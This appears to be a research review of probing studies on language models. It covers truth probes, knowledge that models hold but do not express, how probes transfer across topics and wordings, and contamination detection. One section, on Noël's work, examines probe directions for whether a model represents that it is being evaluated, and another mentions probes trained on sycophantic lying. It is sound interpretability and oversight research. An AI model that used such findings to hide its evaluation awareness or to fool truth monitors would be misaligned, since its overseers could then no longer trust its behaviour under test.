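A probe trained to predict which answers are correct is sometimes more accurate than the model's own answers. Either the model has knowledge that it does not express, or the probe has learned the task or a surface cue from its labels. Held-out questions from the same source cannot distinguish these explanations, because they normally contain the same cues as the training questions. Researchers therefore also test probes on new topics, wordings and formats. Tests on new names similarly revealed the problem with alignment maps that had worked on random networks.

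### Answers that a model ranks highly but never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used another language model to judge which were correct. They then paired every correct answer with every wrong one, and defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. Two correct answers and three wrong ones make six pairs, so a method that ranks five of them correctly scores 0.83.

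This definition puts internal and expressed knowledge on one scale. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden states. The researchers compared it with three scores based on the model's output: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct. The probe beat all three in every model, with an average relative gap of 40%, such as 0.70 versus 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the correct answer never appeared among the 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when the researchers added it by hand.

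The probe is unlikely to have learned these facts from its labels. It trained on about 2,000 other questions, and knowing who wrote one book does not reveal who wrote another. The researchers also chose relations whose answers are hard to guess. But the probe could learn from labelled examples how to judge an answer, while the output scores were computed without labels. A classifier trained on the three output scores with the same labels would show how much of the gap comes from that advantage.

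Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, report a similar gap in OLMo 2, whose training text is public. For rare facts, a linear probe scored 84%, while the model answered 54% of questions correctly. These figures come from different tasks, so their difference doesn't measure the gap. The study's comparison of facts from the training text with events after its cutoff is more useful. Without examples in the prompt, linear probes scored 71% to 83% on the facts from the training text and 51% to 64% on the later events. A truth probe should do badly on facts the model cannot know, whereas a probe that relied only on the style of correct answers would have kept its score unless the style also changed.

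### Separate probes for the correct answer and the chosen one

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear probes on the vector just before the model names an option. They trained the knowledge probe to predict the correct option and the prediction probe to predict the option the model would choose. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent on nine of their eleven benchmarks, and how many percentage points higher the knowledge probe's accuracy was.

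| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 47.8 | +2.5 | 32.6 | +4.1 |
| BBH (algorithmic puzzles) | 51.0 | +4.4 | 45.1 | +5.5 |
| MMLU humanities | 59.9 | +2.6 | 58.6 | +3.4 |
| MMLU science | 65.2 | +0.2 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 72.3 | −0.3 | 75.7 | 0.0 |
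| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | +21.3 | 56.7 | +19.6 |
| BBQ (age bias) | 83.2 | +9.3 | 59.9 | +29.3 |
| BBQ (religious bias) | 79.6 | +0.7 | 67.6 | +10.6 |

The probes' gains over the models are tiny on most tests of factual knowledge, although Park and colleagues write that the probes consistently do better. The large gains come from benchmarks whose correct answers follow a pattern that a probe could learn. In about half of the BBQ questions, the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose it in 13–27% of cases, and the knowledge probes did so in 38–51%. A probe trained on thousands of these questions can learn how often that option is correct, and then needs the vector only to identify the option and when it applies. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, so a probe could learn to reject the most familiar answer. The probes show no gain on science questions, which each require their own facts.

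Park and colleagues suggest instead that the models know the answer but prefer to give a definite one. Their results on BBQ support this. Qwen's accuracy on age bias was 89.7% when it answered freely, compared with 83.2% when it chose from the options. The free answers had a different grader, another language model, but Qwen does seem able to express some of this knowledge. The TruthfulQA results don't support the suggestion, because Qwen's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.7% without the options.

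They also intervened on the models by changing the vector at chosen layers just enough to make the prediction probe's scores match an amplified copy of the knowledge probe's scores. This raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. However, the method passes the knowledge probe's answer to the model, so it would help just as much if the probe had learned the answers itself. The result shows that the model's output depends on the directions the prediction probe reads, but not that the model ordinarily encodes the correct answer without using it.

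The two probes' directions differ more on benchmarks where the gap is larger, with a rank correlation of 0.976 for Llama and a statistically insignificant 0.619 for Qwen. Part of this relationship follows from the setup, because both probes take the same vectors as input and so tend to learn similar weights when the model is usually right and their labels mostly agree.

A probe that reads 4,096 activations, like Llama's, could fit almost any labels for the 2,208 training examples from TruthfulQA, so the evidence for unused knowledge comes mainly from the knowledge probe's accuracy on held-out examples.

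### What transfer can and cannot decide

A probe that has learned patterns specific to one benchmark should fail on another that doesn't share them. When Park and colleagues applied probes from one benchmark to another, many had little effect. But the TruthfulQA probes raised agreement on BBQ's age questions by 5.72 points, even though the number of options and their symbols were different. These probes cannot have learned how often "undetermined" is correct in BBQ, but they may have learned to avoid overconfident answers, which helps on both benchmarks.

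Successful transfer therefore shows only that a probe does not depend on cues found only in its training data. If false statements are usually less probable as text than true ones, a probe could detect that probability instead of truth. It would transfer to every topic where the pattern holds, so testing on many similar topics would not expose the problem, but it would fail on popular misconceptions, which are false but familiar. Even a probe that does detect truth may rely on information that the model never uses.

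A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because the probe may have learned a cue other than truth, the model may not have learned the new facts, or the model may represent truth along different directions for different kinds of statement. Suppose a model represents truth along a direction u for statements about cities and along a perpendicular direction v for arithmetic. A probe trained only on cities will fail on arithmetic, even though the model represents the truth of both kinds of statement. A probe trained on both can succeed on both by using u + v, provided that statements about cities vary little along v and statements about arithmetic vary little along u. Its success would not show that the model has a single direction for truth.

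*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 within its own data set. Probes trained on any of five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but probes trained on sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) did not work on those five. A probe trained on "expectation-inverted" lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on them, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on each. The paper concludes from this that general truth directions exist. That is correct if the term means a direction that a probe can use, but the probe may have combined several narrower directions.

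Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether probes transfer to new data. Azaria and Mitchell trained MLP probes on true and false statements about six topics, testing them on topics left out of training. Average accuracy ranged from 71% to 83%, according to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024). Marks and Tegmark then found linear directions that separated true from false statements and transferred between data sets. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) points out that most of this work used artificial statements rather than claims the models had produced.

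### Truth probes under rewording

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested whether true and false statements remain separable when their wording changes. It added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, reordered their words and translated them into French and Spanish. For each version, the researchers trained a linear probe and an MLP. They then fitted a line relating the probe's AUC to perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the model. A more negative slope means that separability fell faster as the text became less familiar.

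On simple true-or-false statements, all the methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's tables give a slope of −0.46 for the linear probe and −0.43 for the MLP, but its main text swaps the two values. The model's own judgement of whether each statement was correct had a steeper slope of −0.64. The next table compares the probes on those statements and on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

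| Model | True-False: linear | MLP | MMLU: linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.46 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −1.13 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −1.89 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −3.35 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.66 | −0.49 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −1.39 | −1.66 |
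| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

The paper calls these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor cannot go below −1, so their units are unclear. The safest comparison is between the two probes on the same model and data set.

The linear probe held up slightly better than the MLP. Across these eight models and all four data sets, the linear probe's slope was flatter in 19 of 32 comparisons and the MLP's in 11, with two ties. Only three differences exceed twice their combined standard error, and all three are on the true-or-false statements and favour the linear probe. A flatter slope can also mean that a probe started lower and had less room to fall. The study also included two Gemma models, but most of their linear slopes were 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, which suggests that those probes failed to train.

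The researchers trained new probes on each altered data set, so the slopes show whether any probe of a given kind can still separate the altered statements, rather than how well probes transfer. The falls are therefore evidence about the model's representations, which may lose the information any probe would need when a statement is garbled.

Negation had no effect on either kind of probe, and the paper concludes that Levinstein and Herrmann had found a flaw in the trained probes, not in the representations. Its test cannot rule out a flaw in the representations. Suppose the model represents only whether a city and a country belong together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are then both matches, but only the first is true. If every statement in the data set is negated, a newly trained probe can learn reversed weights and classify them all correctly, even though the word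 "not" doesn't change the model's representation. A data set that mixes plain and negated statements would expose the problem.

### One change at a time

When a probe fails on a new data set, the topic, the wording and the way the wrong answers were written have usually all changed. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) separated these changes for medical questions in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. A language model rewrote 500 exam questions as textbook prose, patients' questions, clinical notes and colloquial text, each with a correct and a wrong answer. The researchers used the textbook versions to train linear probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then tested the probes on other facts in all four styles.

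| Change | Average fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialty | 0.03 |
| New writing style | 0.10 |
| New corpus: MMLU's medical questions | 0.12 |
| New corpus: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues rewrote some MedMCQA questions in the format of the training questions and found that format did not explain the largest fall. They suggest that the probes pick up the structure of a data set as well as medical knowledge. Their comparison between style and corpus is slightly uneven. They chose the best layer for each style using that style's test questions but kept the original layer for the new corpora, which makes the fall for writing style look smaller.

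The researchers also asked the model whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as a score, which performed as well as the probes. The probe results are therefore not evidence that the models have medical knowledge they fail to express, unlike the results of Gekhman and colleagues, whose probes beat a similar score.

### A direction depends on its prompt

The wording used to find a probe's direction can matter as much as the wording used to test it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model represents that it is being evaluated. Researchers usually find this direction by taking the average activation on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Marks and Tegmark also built truth directions from differences of means.

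Noël wrote six framings of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Two directions from the same pair, built from separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Two random directions in a space this large would be nearly perpendicular, so directions from different pairs share something, but most of each one is specific to its prompts.

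The choice of prompts also changed the apparent relationship between a model's size and its score. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation was +0.94 with one pair of framings and −0.82 with another. Two published studies had disagreed over whether the score rises or falls with size, and Noël's 36 pairs reproduced both results. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but two other model families also gave both positive and negative correlations.

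Adding test questions barely makes the comparison more reliable, because different prompts rank the models differently. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine prompt pairs, assuming that models differ as much as published scores suggest. The study concerns awareness of evaluation, so it does not show that truth directions vary as much between prompts. But if a truth probe reads the vector after one fixed question, such as "Is this answer medically correct?", the effect of choosing that question is also untested.

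### Beating a classifier that reads only the surface

Noël also found that a classifier using only word counts could separate the "test" and "deployment" examples in the standard test set for evaluation awareness, with an AUC of 0.993. The "test" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" examples are real user requests, so any direction that tracks prompt format will do well on such a set.

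*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) looks for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training text includes the test questions. Researchers can look for it by training a probe to separate suspect questions from questions the model has not seen, but the two sets may also differ in topic or style. Braun therefore counts only the probe's advantage over the strongest classifier built from those surface differences, and also uses a random-label control.

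The requirement is sound, but the correction was noisy. When Braun estimated it repeatedly with different splits of the data, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the chance distribution used for the significance test. Including this uncertainty raised the p-value of the study's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method found no contamination, even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

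Subtracting a surface score also leaves little to measure when that score is high. If word counts alone reach 0.993, a perfect probe can add only 0.007. It is better to match the two sets until the surface classifier scores near chance. For truth probes, that classifier must be too simple to encode the facts, since a well-informed reader can tell true from false from the text alone. Training a word-count classifier on the TruthfulQA or BBQ questions would show how much of Park and colleagues' gains a probe could get from phrasing.

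### Does linearity predict transfer?

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models evaluate sources, shows the clearest advantage for a simple probe. It trained probes in one domain, tested them in another, and averaged the results over six such transfers. For a contrast in the sources' methodology, the linear probe's AUC was 0.83 on Qwen 32B and 0.92 on OLMo 3.1, while the MLP's was 0.67 and 0.84. For whether a source's numbers were valid, both kinds of probe stayed near chance on new domains, although a probe trained and tested within one domain had reached 0.995 on OLMo.

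The linear probe in this study was a difference of means, which is more restricted than most linear probes. It weights each activation by the difference between the two class averages, so it cannot amplify a weak cue as an unregularised linear classifier can. The study's results may reflect this restriction as much as the probe's linearity.

Ye and colleagues' comparison of linear and MLP probes is a poor test of transfer, because a good truth probe should fall to chance on facts the model cannot know. The linear probe scored higher on later events. Averaged over three sizes of OLMo 2, it fell from about 79% on facts in the training text to 56% on later events, while the MLP fell from about 83% to 44%. But the models answered only 33–44% of the later questions correctly, so if the score is the accuracy of judging the models' own answers, a probe that called every answer correct would score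 about the same as the MLP. The MLP may have scored lower because it labelled too many answers as correct.

Other evidence shows no advantage for linear probes or favours non-linear ones. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), an MLP that predicts whether a model's reasoning will reach the correct answer transferred well between school-level and olympiad mathematics, beating every baseline in both directions. Non-linear probes can therefore transfer to new data, although both data sets here are mathematical.

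Whether a probe is linear is at best a weak predictor of how well it transfers to new data. How the test data relate to the training data seems to matter more. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, replacing the linear probe with an MLP did not meaningfully improve results, while the same linear probe's AUC fell by 0.03 on a new specialty and by 0.21 on a new corpus.
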